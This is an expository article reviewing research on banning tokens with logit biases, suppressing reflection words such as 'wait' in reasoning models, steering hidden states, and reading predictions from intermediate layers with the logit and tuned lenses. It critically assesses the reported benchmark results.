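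The Taboo results fit this account but don't test it cleanly, because Candussio and colleagues don't specify which prompt accompanied the bans. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b used the target word about as often under the bans as without constraints, and much less often when instructed. This would make sense if the prompt for the banned runs left out the list of forbidden words. A clean comparison would apply the same ban with and without telling the model about it, and measure hidden states, word choice and guessability in both cases.

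Telling a model to avoid a word is also unreliable when the task depends on that word. In *COT control*, a blog post about pilot experiments, two reasoning models were told to avoid a word central to the question. They almost always used it or a synonym, and the few texts that contained neither were still close to the word in meaning.

### Why banning a string does not ban a concept

A ban on a word may have to cover its capitalized, plural and misspelled forms, as well as the separate tokens for the word with and without a space in front. In an example on OpenAI's help page, someone has no pot and wants recipes that don't call for one. The example bans a single token for "pot", which may leave other forms of the word available.

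A model can also spell a banned word with smaller tokens. Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary includes the token "ime", so if the single token for "time" is banned, the model can still write "t" followed by "ime". It would rarely do this without a ban, because "time" is nearly always a single token in its training text. But with that token banned, the split spelling may become one of the likelier options if the context strongly favors "time".

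The fixed ban in the Taboo experiment prevents this by also banning the fragments that could begin a forbidden word, but it blocks many permitted words too. On the card for *accipicchia*, an Italian exclamation of surprise, one forbidden phrase is *per la miseria*, which contains the common words for "for" and "the". The program treated both as forbidden roots and banned 2,171 tokens, including the start of *larghezza* (width). The backtracking ban avoids most of this by waiting until a word is complete before checking it. With this ban, Gemma had no recorded violations, but about 1.5% of the descriptions by gpt-oss-20b with reasoning still contained a forbidden or related word.

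Even a perfect ban on a word and all its spellings leaves synonyms, descriptions and other languages available. OpenAI's help page notes that a recipe may mention a "saucepan" once "pot" is unavailable. The page treats this as a success, but the recipe still refers to much the same object. The game of Taboo depends on players being able to convey a concept without its usual words. A few of the Taboo descriptions generated under the ban were not in Italian, and a list of Italian roots does not block the English word for the same thing.

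Adding more tokens to the list cannot fully solve the problem, because no list can cover every way to express an idea. A ban on "pot" meant to restrict cooking also affects plant pots and longer words that begin with the token, because it applies wherever the token could appear. To restrict a concept, a system has to judge the meaning of the text, either inside the model or with a separate checker. The absence of a banned word is therefore weak evidence of whether the model computed or expressed the corresponding idea.

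### One bias vector for every context

Logit biases can also improve a model's answers. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) learned one bias for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary. They added the same biases at every step, regardless of the question or the text so far, and did not change the model's weights.

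The idea behind the method is to raise the tokens that tend to lead to correct solutions. The researchers had the model write many solutions to problems with known answers, 64 per problem for a set of competition mathematics called MATH. They checked which final answers were right, sampled positions from the solutions, and computed a score for each token y:

Z(y) = (1/M) Σ c/p

M is the number of sampled positions, and the sum covers those where the model wrote y. At each, c is 1 if the solution was right and 0 if it was wrong, and p is the probability the model assigned to y.

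Dividing by p, the token's probability, stops common tokens from scoring high just because they are common. Suppose the model writes "so" with probability 0.8 and "hence" with probability 0.2 at a certain step. Half of the solutions that continue with "so" are correct, and three quarters of those that continue with "hence" are correct. Out of 100 solutions, 40 are correct and continue with "so", and 15 are correct and continue with "hence". Dividing these counts by the probabilities gives 50 and 75, so "hence" scores higher even though it appears in fewer correct solutions.

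To compute a token's bias, add a small constant to its score, take the logarithm, and subtract the average of these logarithms over the vocabulary. The constant limits the effect of rare tokens. If we ignore it, "hence" gets a bias 0.41 higher than "so", which multiplies the odds of "hence" relative to "so" by 1.5.

The ideal correction would depend on context. At each step, it would add to each token's logit the logarithm of the probability that the solution will be correct if the model chooses that token next. The model would then write exactly as it does when its uncorrected solutions are correct. A single vector can achieve this only if the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities of leading to a correct solution is the same in every context.

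Cohen and colleagues prove that a fixed vector improves the average result if it is close enough to the ideal correction, but the condition is very strict. With right-or-wrong scoring and solutions of 1,024 tokens, the proof guarantees an improvement only if the combined error over the whole vocabulary is below about 0.022 at every step. The evidence that the method works therefore comes from the experiments.

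On 5,000 MATH problems, accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.1%, a net gain of about 142 problems. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, but that was a gain of only three questions out of 45 and could easily be chance. A version with only 32 biases, each shared by a group of similar tokens, stayed close to the original model. Fine-tuning about ten million parameters worked better than either version, because it can change how the model responds to each problem.

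To see how the vector worked, the researchers measured the average change in each token's log-probability at the positions where the biased model wrote it. Only 137 tokens became more likely, while 5,602 became less likely. Two strings that end an answer increased the most, becoming about five times as likely. Words such as "Moreover", "However" and "Therefore" became about half as likely, as did "Question" and similar words that often begin a new exercise. The vector also suppressed personal names, web-page fragments and arbitrary numbers. Some mathematical terms, such as "Equation", became less likely too, perhaps because they often began long or unhelpful detours.

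Some of the choices look like noise. The vector favoured the geometry label "AC" but suppressed "AE", and favoured several three-digit numbers that have no general connection with correct answers. Cohen and colleagues attribute some of these effects to rare tokens and quirks of the data. They suggest that the useful part of the vector makes the model more likely to format its answer clearly and less likely to stray from the problem.

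The vector that produced the gain contains no information about any particular problem, so it cannot supply a missing theorem or the right number. The problem-specific content of every new correct answer therefore came from the original model's computation. In this limited sense, the model could already do more than its original output showed.

But changing a few words can lead to a different line of working, in which the model computes the answer for the first time, so the gain doesn't show that the model had already computed these answers without stating them. Some of the gain may also come from more solutions finishing within the token limit. Before the change, Llama's solutions to MATH problems averaged 941 tokens, close to the limit of 1,024, and a solution cut off there may never state a final answer.

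A second vector, trained to shorten answers, reduced this average to 864 tokens. It suppressed explanations and words that introduce checks, including "Check", much as a ban on "wait" targets self-checking in reasoning models. Cohen and colleagues warn that shortening answers too aggressively can remove useful verification along with padding.

Biases that change with context can do much more, but they also bring in outside information. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025), Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues compute a new adjustment at each step from two small models, one of which has learned to reason at length:

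adjusted logits = large model's logits + α × (small reasoning model's logits − small ordinary model's logits)

The number α sets the strength of the guidance. A model with 32 billion parameters improved by 21.5% relative to its original score, averaged over six benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding, when using a guide about one twenty-first of its size. Training the guide further on the large model's mistakes raised the gain to 24.2%. The guide reads each problem and can contribute its own reasoning steps, so these gains are weaker evidence about what the large model could already do than the gains from a fixed vector.

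### Which services still offer these controls

Many of these experiments need access to logits, and commercial services differ in how much access they give. OpenAI's help page still explains how to use logit bias, using the older model gpt-3.5-turbo as its example. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat interface, said that support for settings varies between models, particularly for newer reasoning models.

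Users of OpenAI's developer forum report that the company's reasoning models do not return log-probabilities. The thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" for the GPT-5 series. According to a post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, the restriction goes back to o1-preview and also applies to gpt-5-chat, a variant without reasoning. There is less evidence about logit bias, but a third-party summary, *openai chat completions*, lists both logit bias and log-probabilities as unavailable for the reasoning models.

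Other services still list both settings. The interface documentation of Weights & Biases, a machine learning tools company, included them in May 2026, though some models on the service may not support them. Cohen and colleagues cite documentation for logit bias from Microsoft Azure and Fireworks AI, and from vLLM, llama.cpp and LM Studio, three programs for running open models. Researchers who run an open model on their own hardware can read and change every logit and inspect the hidden states.

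## Suppressing reflection words in reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. A trace can run to thousands of tokens and often contains words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". Researchers call these words reflection markers because, after writing one, the model often rechecks a step, corrects a mistake or tries another method. The word "wait" may help cause the check, since every later position can attend to it, or it may only be a sign of a check that the hidden state had already made likely.

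Banning the word can only partly separate these possibilities. Suppose that, at the end of a step, a model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.8, "But" 0.12 and "So" 0.08. Banning "Wait" raises "But" to 0.6 and "So" to 0.4. If the model checks its work after "But" just as it would have after "Wait", the ban has changed little besides the wording. If "But" is banned too, the model has to write "So" and may carry on without checking.

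### NoWait

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, banned 17 words and called the method NoWait. To choose the words, they ran QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, 32 times on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and looked for the most frequent words in its output. The final list includes "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", as well as common words such as "but", "however", "check", "another", "other", "now" and "any". They banned every token that contained a listed word, except accidental matches such as "Ohio", which contains "oh".

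Each model could use up to 32,768 tokens per problem. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the ban, averaged over several runs. The first three models learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The other five are distilled, which means they learned by imitating text from a stronger model.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
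| QwQ-32B | 73.3 → 71.3 | 66.7 → 68.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 70.0 → 69.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.7 → 73.3 | 78.0 → 61.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3 → 72.7 | 74.6 → 60.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.0 → 65.3 | 70.0 → 56.7 |
| Llama-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 39.3 → 30.7 | 44.7 → 33.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 34.7 → 26.7 | 40.0 → 31.3 |

For the first three models, the ban shortened the text by 13% to 31% on these problems and an easier mathematics set, and accuracy barely changed. With 30 problems and five runs, a difference of two percentage points is only three attempts out of 150. All the distilled models lost accuracy, by up to 17 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models depend on the banned words because they learned by copying whole traces that contained them.

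That contrast is less clear than it looks. Without the ban, the three smaller Qwen3 models all scored higher on AIME 2025 than Qwen3-32B, which is surprising. With the ban, Qwen3-32B was only three points ahead of Qwen3-14B, so much of the difference in their losses comes from the larger model's low starting score. Qwen3-32B also lost six points on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest of the GPQA questions. Qwen3-4B's score on the same test rose from 53.5% to 76.3%, far above every larger Qwen3 model, which looks more like a scoring problem than an effect of the ban.

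Banning reflection words reduced accuracy far less than removing the reasoning altogether. Wang and colleagues also tried NoThink, which skips the reasoning by inserting a sentence at the start that says the thinking is finished. QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 46.7% and Qwen3-32B's to 25.3%, though these runs also had a smaller token budget. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports a similar drop in accuracy across several models. Stronger instructions to answer without reasoning lowered accuracy by about 15 points on open-ended tasks, but hardly at all on yes-or-no questions. Much of the visible reasoning therefore contributes to the answer, even if particular words in it do not.

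In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, QvQ-72B-Preview, a model that accepts images, answered a question about a pendulum in a video. Banning the listed words shortened its trace from 2,119 tokens to 445. The shorter trace is in English except for three words that replace banned ones: the Chinese for "any" and "another" and the Spanish for "other". It mostly describes the video and never discusses the physics, yet it ends with the same answer as the longer trace. A reader can't tell from the text whether the model worked out the answer internally or guessed it.

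### The thinking-token penalty

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, tested a similar ban on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a much smaller distilled model. They banned eight expressions: "wait", "hmm", "hold on", "okay", "alternatively", "maybe", "but" and "however". They call the method a thinking-token penalty, after an earlier, milder version that only lowered the logits of such words.

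Over six sets of mathematics problems, the ban shortened the average answer by 30.6%, from 6,105 tokens to 4,234, while the average score barely changed, from 43.9 to 44.0. Scores fell by between 1.5 and 1.7 points on four of the sets and rose by 0.8 and 1.8 points on the other two.

The token limit helps explain why the average did not fall. Each answer could have at most 8,192 tokens, and the unaltered model used 7,410 on average for AIME 2024, so it must have reached the limit on many problems. Ding and colleagues found that failures due to excessive reflection or cut-off answers fell from 86% to 37% under the ban. If these are shares of all wrong answers, other errors must have grown from 14% to 63% of a total that hardly changed. The ban would then have let the model finish more answers, but many of the additional ones would have been wrong.

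*Don't Overthink It*, a survey of efficient reasoning by Yue, Du and colleagues (2025), classes NoWait and the milder penalty as forms of "early exit", methods that end the reasoning once the model has enough to answer, though neither one tests whether the model has enough. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) argues that NoWait's blanket ban can disrupt the reasoning and lower accuracy. It proposes a competing method that leaves the words in place and treats each one as a cue to test whether the reasoning so far is sufficient.

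### How one "wait" leads to another

Ding and colleagues also tested the reverse of a ban by inserting a "wait" into each of 100 answers that contained none. Over the next 20 positions, the probability of another "wait" rose by a factor of about 100.

The model did not choose the inserted word, so its hidden state before that point cannot explain why further "waits" became more likely. The word itself changed the later computation. Muennighoff and colleagues had already used this kind of effect deliberately in a method called budget forcing, which adds "wait" where a model would otherwise stop reasoning. The word therefore does more than mark something that has already happened, but further "waits" do not necessarily mean that the model has found a mistake.

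The factor of 100 doesn't show how often a second "wait" would follow. If the original probability was 0.0001, the new one would be only 0.01. Ding and colleagues also report an average probability of 0.88 for "wait" at 492 places where the model wrote it, and they interpret this as overconfidence. But measuring only places where the model wrote the word favours high probabilities, and so does taking those places from the 100 answers with the most "waits". The count is also puzzling, since 492 is about five per answer, whereas the paper's other averages imply nearly 40.

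Self-reinforcement makes the results of a ban harder to interpret. Removing the first "wait" also makes later ones less likely, so a ban can shorten the output by thousands of tokens even if each "wait" had little effect on its own. The reduction in length alone does not show how many of the removed passages were useful checks.

### A longer list and two kinds of control

Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, asked whether models still check their reasoning without reflection markers, and whether banning these markers has a different effect from banning other words. They tested the 1.5B and 7B versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen on 6,510 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks; 12,032 from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects; 1,319 school arithmetic problems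 from GSM8K; and the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

In prompt suppression, the model was instructed to use formal, objective language and avoid a list of words. In token suppression, the program blocked the words and left the prompt unchanged. When a word had several tokens, the program blocked only the last one. For example, if "Alternatively" has three tokens, the model could still write the first two but not the third.

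Two control lists used other words in place of the markers. One contained arbitrary words such as "near" and "large". The other contained words chosen to match the markers' frequency in each model's answers to each benchmark. The table gives the accuracy of the first sampled answer, in percent.

| Model and condition | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, unaltered | 28.0 | 7.7 | 15.1 | 78.6 |
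| 1.5B, told to avoid markers | 33.1 | 9.4 | 6.7 | 78.2 |
| 1.5B, markers banned | 28.5 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 75.6 |
| 1.5B, arbitrary words banned | 25.7 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 74.6 |
| 1.5B, frequency-matched words banned | 27.5 | 8.2 | 10.0 | 74.4 |
| 7B, unaltered | 63.7 | 38.7 | 21.6 | 91.2 |
| 7B, told to avoid markers | 61.6 | 32.7 | 23.3 | 87.7 |
| 7B, markers banned | 66.0 | 41.5 | 23.4 | 89.5 |
| 7B, arbitrary words banned | 61.5 | 39.0 | 20.1 | 88.8 |
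| 7B, frequency-matched words banned | 64.9 | 39.4 | 20.5 | 88.4 |

Banning the markers raised the 7B model's scores on three benchmarks but lowered its score on GSM8K. It also lowered the 1.5B model's scores on both mathematics sets. In every case, banning the markers gave a better result than banning either set of control words, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the markers have a specific role in how the model organises its visible reasoning.

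Some of the gains were also not specific to the markers. On BIG-Bench Hard, banning frequency-matched words raised the 7B model's score by 1.2 points, compared with 2.3 for banning the markers. On MMLU-Pro, both control bans raised scores slightly. On GSM8K, every ban lowered scores, though the marker ban lowered them least. The frequency-matched lists include words that are hard to write without, such as "that", "which" and "when", so part of the marker ban's advantage may be that the markers are easier to replace.

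Yu and colleagues stress the results for repeated attempts. With 16 tries per AIME problem, the 7B model found at least one correct answer for 48.1% of the problems without the ban and 58.8% with it. They take this as evidence that the ban makes correct lines of reasoning easier to reach. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses are unlikely, but the gain is only about three problems. Repeated attempts are much weaker evidence on multiple-choice tests, because 16 random guesses at a question with five options include the right one 97% of the time. A method that only makes the answers more varied can therefore raise the score.

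### The token limit and the word list

Yu and colleagues allowed at most 4,096 tokens per answer. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the same 7B model used an average of 7,755 tokens on AIME 2024, nearly twice that limit. It scored 34.7% in those experiments, and NoWait lowered its score by eight points. Under Yu and colleagues' limit it scored 21.6%, and banning the markers raised its score by nearly two points. The word lists and other settings also differed, but a tight limit favours any method that shortens answers, because an answer cut off before its conclusion counts as wrong.

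The 1.5B model's MMLU-Pro score is another sign that many answers never reached a usable conclusion. The unaltered model scored 7.7%, while random guessing would score at least 10% because questions have up to ten options. The length limit can't explain everything, since this model also lost a third of its AIME score under the ban, even though shorter answers should have helped.

The AIME results are imprecise because the test has only 30 problems. The 1.5B model's fall from 15.1% to 10.1% is a difference of one and a half problems per run. All the AIME scores for prompt suppression are whole numbers of problems out of 30, as a single run would produce, although the paper describes its results as averages of five. Under prompt suppression, the 1.5B model solves two problems with one attempt and seven with two attempts. On average, a second attempt can at most double the number solved, so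 chance probably produced part of the increase.

Another problem is the marker list, whose 35 entries include "I", "we", "Let", "Using", "Consider" and "Test" as well as "wait" and "hmm". Banning "we" and "Let" rules out ordinary mathematical phrases such as "we get" and "Let x be the number of apples". The experiment therefore tested a general change of style, and its results can't be credited to the reflection words alone. The list also omits "but", "however" and "check", which NoWait bans and which can introduce a correction.

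Researchers have no agreed list of reflection words. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), a study of where "wait" comes from, reports that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 counted ten words as reflective, including "mistake", "retry" and "wrong". It also describes a published word list for measuring a model's self-doubt that does not contain "wait".

### Whether the checking continues

To find out whether the models still checked their work, Yu and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4-mini, classify the answers. An answer counted as reflective if it rechecked a step, recalculated a result, corrected a mistake or tried another method, before or after reaching a conclusion. Merely expressing doubt or confidence did not count.

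The token ban removed the banned words, but on GSM8K almost none of the 7B model's reflective answers became unreflective. Most either stayed in the same category or moved between checking during the working and checking after it. The instruction moved many answers to the unreflective category, but it did not reliably remove the words. On MMLU-Pro, it sometimes made "wait" more frequent.

In one GSM8K answer written under the ban, the model checked its work without the banned words. It reached a contradiction while counting apples, wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and changed its answer from 170 to 350, because the first total had left out the sister's apples. The correction begins with "But", which was not on the list of banned words.

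Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is a weak point. Its instructions illustrate reflection with passages that contain "Wait", so it might miss checks phrased in other ways. That error would make checking seem rarer under the ban, so it would not explain why checking persisted. The judge also had to classify incomplete answers without any checking as unreflective. This rule could make checking seem more common under the ban, which may have let more answers reach a final check before the token limit. This matters less for GSM8K, where answers are usually short, than for AIME.

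### Words that go with wrong answers

Wrong answers tend to contain more reflection markers. Ding and colleagues counted twice as many in incorrect answers as in correct ones. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured how probable each word was as the next token at each blank line in a trace, then compared traces that ended in right and wrong answers. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, "Wait" had an average probability of 15.4% in correct traces and 25.8% in incorrect ones, while "Therefore" averaged 4.1% in correct traces and 1.6% in incorrect ones.

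Hard problems call for more reconsideration, and models also get more of them wrong, so an association between "wait" and errors doesn't show that the word causes them. Hwang and colleagues suggest that "wait" often appears when a model is trying to repair faulty reasoning.

To see what each "wait" did, Hwang and colleagues cut traces short at successive points, asked the model for an answer and computed the probability of the correct one. In successful traces, this probability often jumped suddenly. They call a "wait" before the jump a "rethink" and one after it a "recall". A rethink typically continues with "but actually", and a recall with "let me double-check". The labels depend on the position of the jump, so a rethink shortly before the jump does not show that the "wait" caused it.

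The same reflection word can be much more likely to lead to progress in one model than in another. Hwang and colleagues compared the 32B model with s1.1-32B. Both started from the same base model, but the 32B model was trained on about 800,000 reasoning examples and s1.1-32B on about 1,000. Although s1.1-32B used about one and a half times as many rethinks, a rethink in the 32B model was about four times as likely to lead to a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the probability of the correct answer. The model trained on fewer examples had learned to write "wait" but had not learned as well when to write it or what to do next.

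Hwang and colleagues then banned the words that were associated with wrong answers, which should have raised accuracy if those words caused the errors. Averaged over three benchmarks, accuracy instead fell from 81.0% to 77.3% in the 32B model and from 74.7% to 70.1% in QwQ-32B. It rose slightly in s1.1-32B, from 70.2% to 71.2%.

These are the clearest results in which suppression hurts larger models, but they don't isolate the effect of suppressing "wait". The list of suppressed words for the 32B model also contains "In" and "If". The list for QwQ-32B is "This", "If", "In", "The" and "Alternatively". It doesn't include "Wait", and banning "The" could harm any text. One of the three benchmarks is AIME 2024, and if it counts for a third of the average, a change of three or four problems could account for the 32B model's entire drop. Hwang and colleagues describe their analyses as correlational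 and say that only targeted interventions on individual "waits" could establish what each one does.

### Changing the state before "wait"

None of these bans changed the hidden state just before the first banned word. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) changed that state in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They cut the model's reasoning traces immediately before "wait".

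A crosscoder was trained to divide the hidden state into interpretable parts. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models at once, in this case the reasoning model and the base model it was made from. It had 32,768 features, all taken from the residual stream after layer 15.

The researchers then estimated how much each feature contributed to the probability of "wait":

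contribution of feature j = P(wait) − P(wait with feature j set to zero)

If the probability of "wait" is 0.40 with a feature and 0.25 without it, the feature contributes 0.15. A negative contribution means the feature makes "wait" less likely. Computing this exactly would require running the model separately for each feature on each text, so Troitskii and colleagues used a standard approximation. They calculated how sensitive the probability is to a small change in the hidden state and multiplied this by the size and direction of each feature. They kept the 50 features that raised the probability of "wait" most and the 50 that lowered it most.

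Finally, they steered the model with each of these 100 features, starting at the token before the first "wait" and continuing for up to 200 new tokens. The task was to find three prime numbers that add up to 100. Depending on the feature, the model returned to its original approach, brought in loosely related facts, repeated that it did not know, or wrapped up its answer. Steering in the opposite direction along the wrap-up feature made the model look for other possibilities.

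Many of the features that raised the probability of "wait" had little other effect. Strong steering with them made the model write "wait" over and over, and steering the other way made the word disappear. Troitskii and colleagues suspect that these features contribute only to producing the word. The more varied reasoning came mostly from features that lowered the probability of "wait". The model's internal state just before the word therefore seems to contain some directions that affect the word and others that affect what the model does next. Banning "wait" can imitate the effect of suppressing the word through the first set of directions, but it does not change the directions that affect what the model does next.

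The researchers also steered the model with each of four features on 100 problems from a mathematics benchmark, for the first 100 tokens only. Without steering, it solved 81. With the three features that made "wait" less likely, it solved 84, 81 and 79, and its answers grew by 21% to 39%. With the one that made "wait" more likely, it solved 61, and its answers grew by 45%. The features made answers longer without reliably improving accuracy.

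At the highest steering strength, the added vector was one and a half times as long as the hidden state, and some of the resulting text was barely coherent. The study has no comparison with random vectors of the same length, so it's unclear how much of the change came from the particular feature and how much from general disruption. The detailed examples come from a single prompt. The results show that these directions can shape reasoning, but because the steering continued at every new token, they don't show that the single state before "wait" would have done so alone.

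### Why a harmless ban does not make the earlier state idle

If a ban leaves accuracy unchanged on a fair test with enough room to finish, the model did not need the banned word to reach that accuracy, but it may still have needed to check its work. It may have done so in other words, as in the problem about the apples. It may instead have skipped checks that would only have confirmed a correct result. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-32B went through essentially the same algebra five times without the ban, but made only two brief checks with it. Or the model may have lost some correct answers by skipping useful checks and gained about as many by finishing in time, which would fit the change in errors that Ding and colleagues found.

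The hidden state before the banned word could have mattered in all these cases, because later positions can still attend to it. If the state contained a sign that the last step was wrong, the model could use that information after "But" or any other word. Accuracy should stay the same under a ban if the correction depended on that state and "wait" was one of several ways to begin the sentence, but also if the check was useless.

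A model can also revise an answer without writing a reflection word or any other text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a model that reasons through repeated internal updates instead of text. The study counts a reversal when one option leads for at least three steps in a row, another then leads for at least three, and the second becomes the final answer. Reversals occurred in 32% of cases, and the new answer was correct in 52% of them. Accuracy was 34% higher in cases with a reversal than in those without. This comparison is correlational, and the model works differently from those that write out their reasoning.

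*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares interventions on the text with interventions on hidden states in models that write out their reasoning. In one test, the researchers steer the model along a confidence-linked direction at the end of a sentence that proposes an answer. In another, they replace or follow that sentence with an uncertain one that contains the same answer. They measure the probability of a backtracking word but treat it as a limited guide to whether the model has settled on its answer, so they also record whether the reasoning ends soon afterwards. They allow extra room for "superficial" backtracking, in which the model writes such a word but keeps its answer.

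A more direct test would hold the word fixed. Researchers could steer the model's internal state before "wait", force the model to write "wait" anyway, and then stop steering. If the text that followed still changed, the state must have influenced the reasoning other than through the choice of that word.

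## Reading predictions from intermediate layers

The output layer normally runs only on the last hidden state. Someone with the weights can also run it on earlier hidden states to see which tokens the model would predict if it stopped partway through. Researchers call this kind of method a lens. The resulting list of tokens and probabilities is easy to read but also easy to over-interpret, because the top token may be an early prediction of the next token, a concept the model needs for its answer, or only the nearest token to a vector that doesn't represent a word.

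### The logit lens

A blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The method takes the hidden state h after some layer, skips the remaining layers, and applies the final normalisation, the unembedding W and the softmax as usual:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

In the toy model, the hidden state at the last position starts as (0.5, 0.5), becomes (1.5, 0) after the first layer and ends as (2, 1). If the final normalisation rescales every vector to the length of (2, 1), the logit lens gives these probabilities:

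| Stage | Normalised state | "time" | "midnight" | "hill" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1.58, 1.58) | 0.453 | 0.453 | 0.093 |
| After the first layer | (2.24, 0) | 0.824 | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| After the second layer | (2, 1) | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

The model never computes the probabilities in the first two rows. Its second layer receives the vector (1.5, 0), and nothing in the network depends on 0.824.

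An intermediate state isn't guaranteed to give meaningful predictions when passed through the output layer. A network could rotate its vectors by a different amount after each layer, correct for the rotation in the next one, and produce the same text, but the logit lens would show nonsense. According to *interpreting GPT*, this doesn't happen because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the coordinates tend to keep their meaning. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

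nostalgebraist tried the lens on a 48-layer version of GPT-2, using the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. After "an aut", some layers favoured "oreceptor" before the model settled on "oregressive". After "model with 175", an early favourite was "million" and the final one was a comma, although the real text continues with "billion". By the middle layers, the token that would eventually win usually ranked high. The readouts almost never looked like the token the model had just read, and nostalgebraist inferred that the model turns its input into a guess at the next token almost at once and then refines the guess.

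One example fits this account less well. In a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" became the top prediction only in the last few layers. The word was already available at an earlier position, but a readout at the last position could not show that. nostalgebraist warned that the lens shows only part of what the hidden states contain.

### The tuned lens

The logit lens fails on several other models, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) report in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. On GPT-Neo-2.7B it produced nothing sensible before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token in more than half the layers was often the one the model had just read.

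Readouts can be biased even where they look sensible. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large amount of text, once for the lens and once for the model's real output. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. By the same measure, the outputs of two Pythia models differed by only 0.0068 bits, even though one model is about 75 times larger than the other. The bias matters if we treat the readouts as a belief that the model revises from layer to layer. A rational forecaster's estimates shouldn't drift in a predictable direction, because the forecaster could correct for the drift in advance.

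Belrose and colleagues trace these problems to two causes. The logit lens replaces everything the later layers would add with zero, but what they add is not zero on average. The coordinates also change their meaning somewhat with depth, so the output layer misreads early states. The tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b)

A and b initially have no effect. Training then adjusts them to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final ones, while the model's weights stay fixed. Because the target is the model's output rather than the correct next token, training doesn't push the lens to learn facts that the model lacks. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better in every model family tested. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B,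 a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B.

The toy model shows that a tuned lens can match the final output by adding information that the hidden state lacks. Suppose the second layer adds (0.5, 1) to every hidden state. Training would then set b to (0.5, 1), and after the first layer the tuned lens would turn (1.5, 0) into (2, 1) and give "midnight" a probability of 0.245. This matches the final output perfectly, but the evidence for "midnight" came from the lens, because the hidden state after the first layer contained none.

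Researchers still use the simpler logit lens widely. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) built a browser version for people without technical training. They first held a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students, one of whom gave Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several readouts from earlier layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student could not tell whether this showed anything about the model in general. Lincroft and colleagues caution that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks high at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear among the high-ranking tokens.

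### English words on the way to Chinese

In the best-known use of the logit lens, the intermediate layers predict a word in the wrong language. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, gave Llama-2 models four French words with their Chinese translations, then the word "fleur" and an opening quotation mark. The correct next token is 花, "flower". They also used German and Russian words, and tasks in which the model repeated a word or filled a gap in a sentence. All 139 Chinese target words were single tokens with single-token English translations, so the researchers could read the probabilities of both words directly from the lens at every layer.

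In the translation task, neither word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply, although the prompt contained no English word for the answer. The Chinese word's probability overtook it later and rose steeply in the last five layers. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, English dominated from about layer 41 to layer 70.

Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens rather than the tuned lens for this experiment. A tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, which here is Chinese, so it would have learned to convert English-looking states into Chinese predictions, hiding the effect.

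The model may translate the French word into English and then into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues prefer the interpretation that the middle layers represent the concept of a flower. The vector for that concept lies closer to the unembedding row for "flower" than to the row for 花, because about 90% of the training text was English and only 0.13% was Chinese. English would then be the language closest to the model's concepts, but the model would not translate through it.

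They support this with a measure of how closely a hidden state aligns with the rows of the unembedding, on a scale where a typical row scores 100%. The score was only about 20% up to layer 70, then rose to 30% as Chinese replaced English in the lens's predictions. Most of the middle-layer vector therefore pointed in directions that barely affect the logits, so the lens cannot show what those directions encode. The lens can also exaggerate a slight bias towards English, because softmax makes "flower" 20 times as probable as 花 when its logit is just 3 higher.

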